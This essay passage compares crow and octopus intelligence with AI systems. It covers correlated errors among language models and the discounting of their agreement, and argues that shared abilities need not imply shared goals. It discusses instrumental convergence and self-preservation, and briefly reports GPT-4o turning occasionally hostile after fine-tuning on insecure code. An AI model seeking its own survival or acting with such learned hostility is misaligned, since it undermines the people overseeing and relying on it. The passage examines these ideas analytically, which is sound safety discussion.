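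This doesn't imply that the systems will fail in similar ways. Two systems that answer a question correctly must agree, but there are often many ways to be wrong. If a question has one right answer and three wrong ones, two systems that pick wrong answers at random will agree only a third of the time.

Language models agree on wrong answers more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that their errors are especially similar when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Spiro compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

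We can estimate what a correlation like this does to the value of a second opinion. If *n* forecasters make errors of similar size with an average correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts is worth about as much as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For the three models, this is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. For three people with a correlation of 0.2, within the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives for human forecasters, it would be about 2.1. The true gap between models and people may be smaller, because the human figures come from earlier research rather than the same 568 questions, and a surprising event can make all forecasters wrong at once.

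These similarities are at least as likely to come from shared training data and methods as from a universal law of intelligence. They are a good reason not to treat agreement among several language models as independent confirmation, but they give little reason to expect a future system with different data and a different learning rule to make the same mistakes, or any AI system to fail where a crow would.

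### Why similar abilities don't imply similar goals

Crows live among other crows, and some use deception to protect their stored food from thieves. Most octopuses live alone and have little use for alliances or a good reputation. If both animals are flexibly intelligent, they use that intelligence for very different kinds of life. We therefore can't tell whether an animal wants company from its ability to solve unfamiliar problems alone.

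Even octopuses can differ in how social they are. Astronomy (2015) describes the larger Pacific striped octopus as living in groups and sharing dens. Its brain presumably has much the same plan as those of its solitary relatives, so neither problem-solving ability nor brain plan seems to determine whether an animal seeks out others. The theorems about world models are consistent with this, because an agent can use the same knowledge to pursue many different goals.

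A common reply is that agents with different final goals may still share intermediate ones, because survival and plentiful resources help with most goals. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. The argument is reasonable for some capable agents, but animals are poor evidence for it. Crows and octopuses both avoid danger, but so do much simpler animals, because evolution selected for survival directly. To test whether intelligence alone leads to self-preservation, researchers would need capable systems whose training had not rewarded it.

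Kulveit and Hadshar also doubt that animals pursue goals very consistently. Predicting what an animal will do usually requires knowing its instincts and habits as well as what it wants. They suggest that pursuing goals more consistently may take too much information processing to be worthwhile. AI systems might face a different trade-off, so they won't necessarily share animals' inconsistency or their will to survive.

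Training could make an AI's goals either safer or more dangerous than an animal's. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that human goals came from a mixture of competing pressures, and that an AI trained only on something like human values might keep to them more reliably than people do. That depends on whether developers can specify those values and whether the AI learns them as intended. GPT-4o was occasionally hostile after it was fine-tuned on insecure code, which shows that a model can learn more than its training examples seem to teach.
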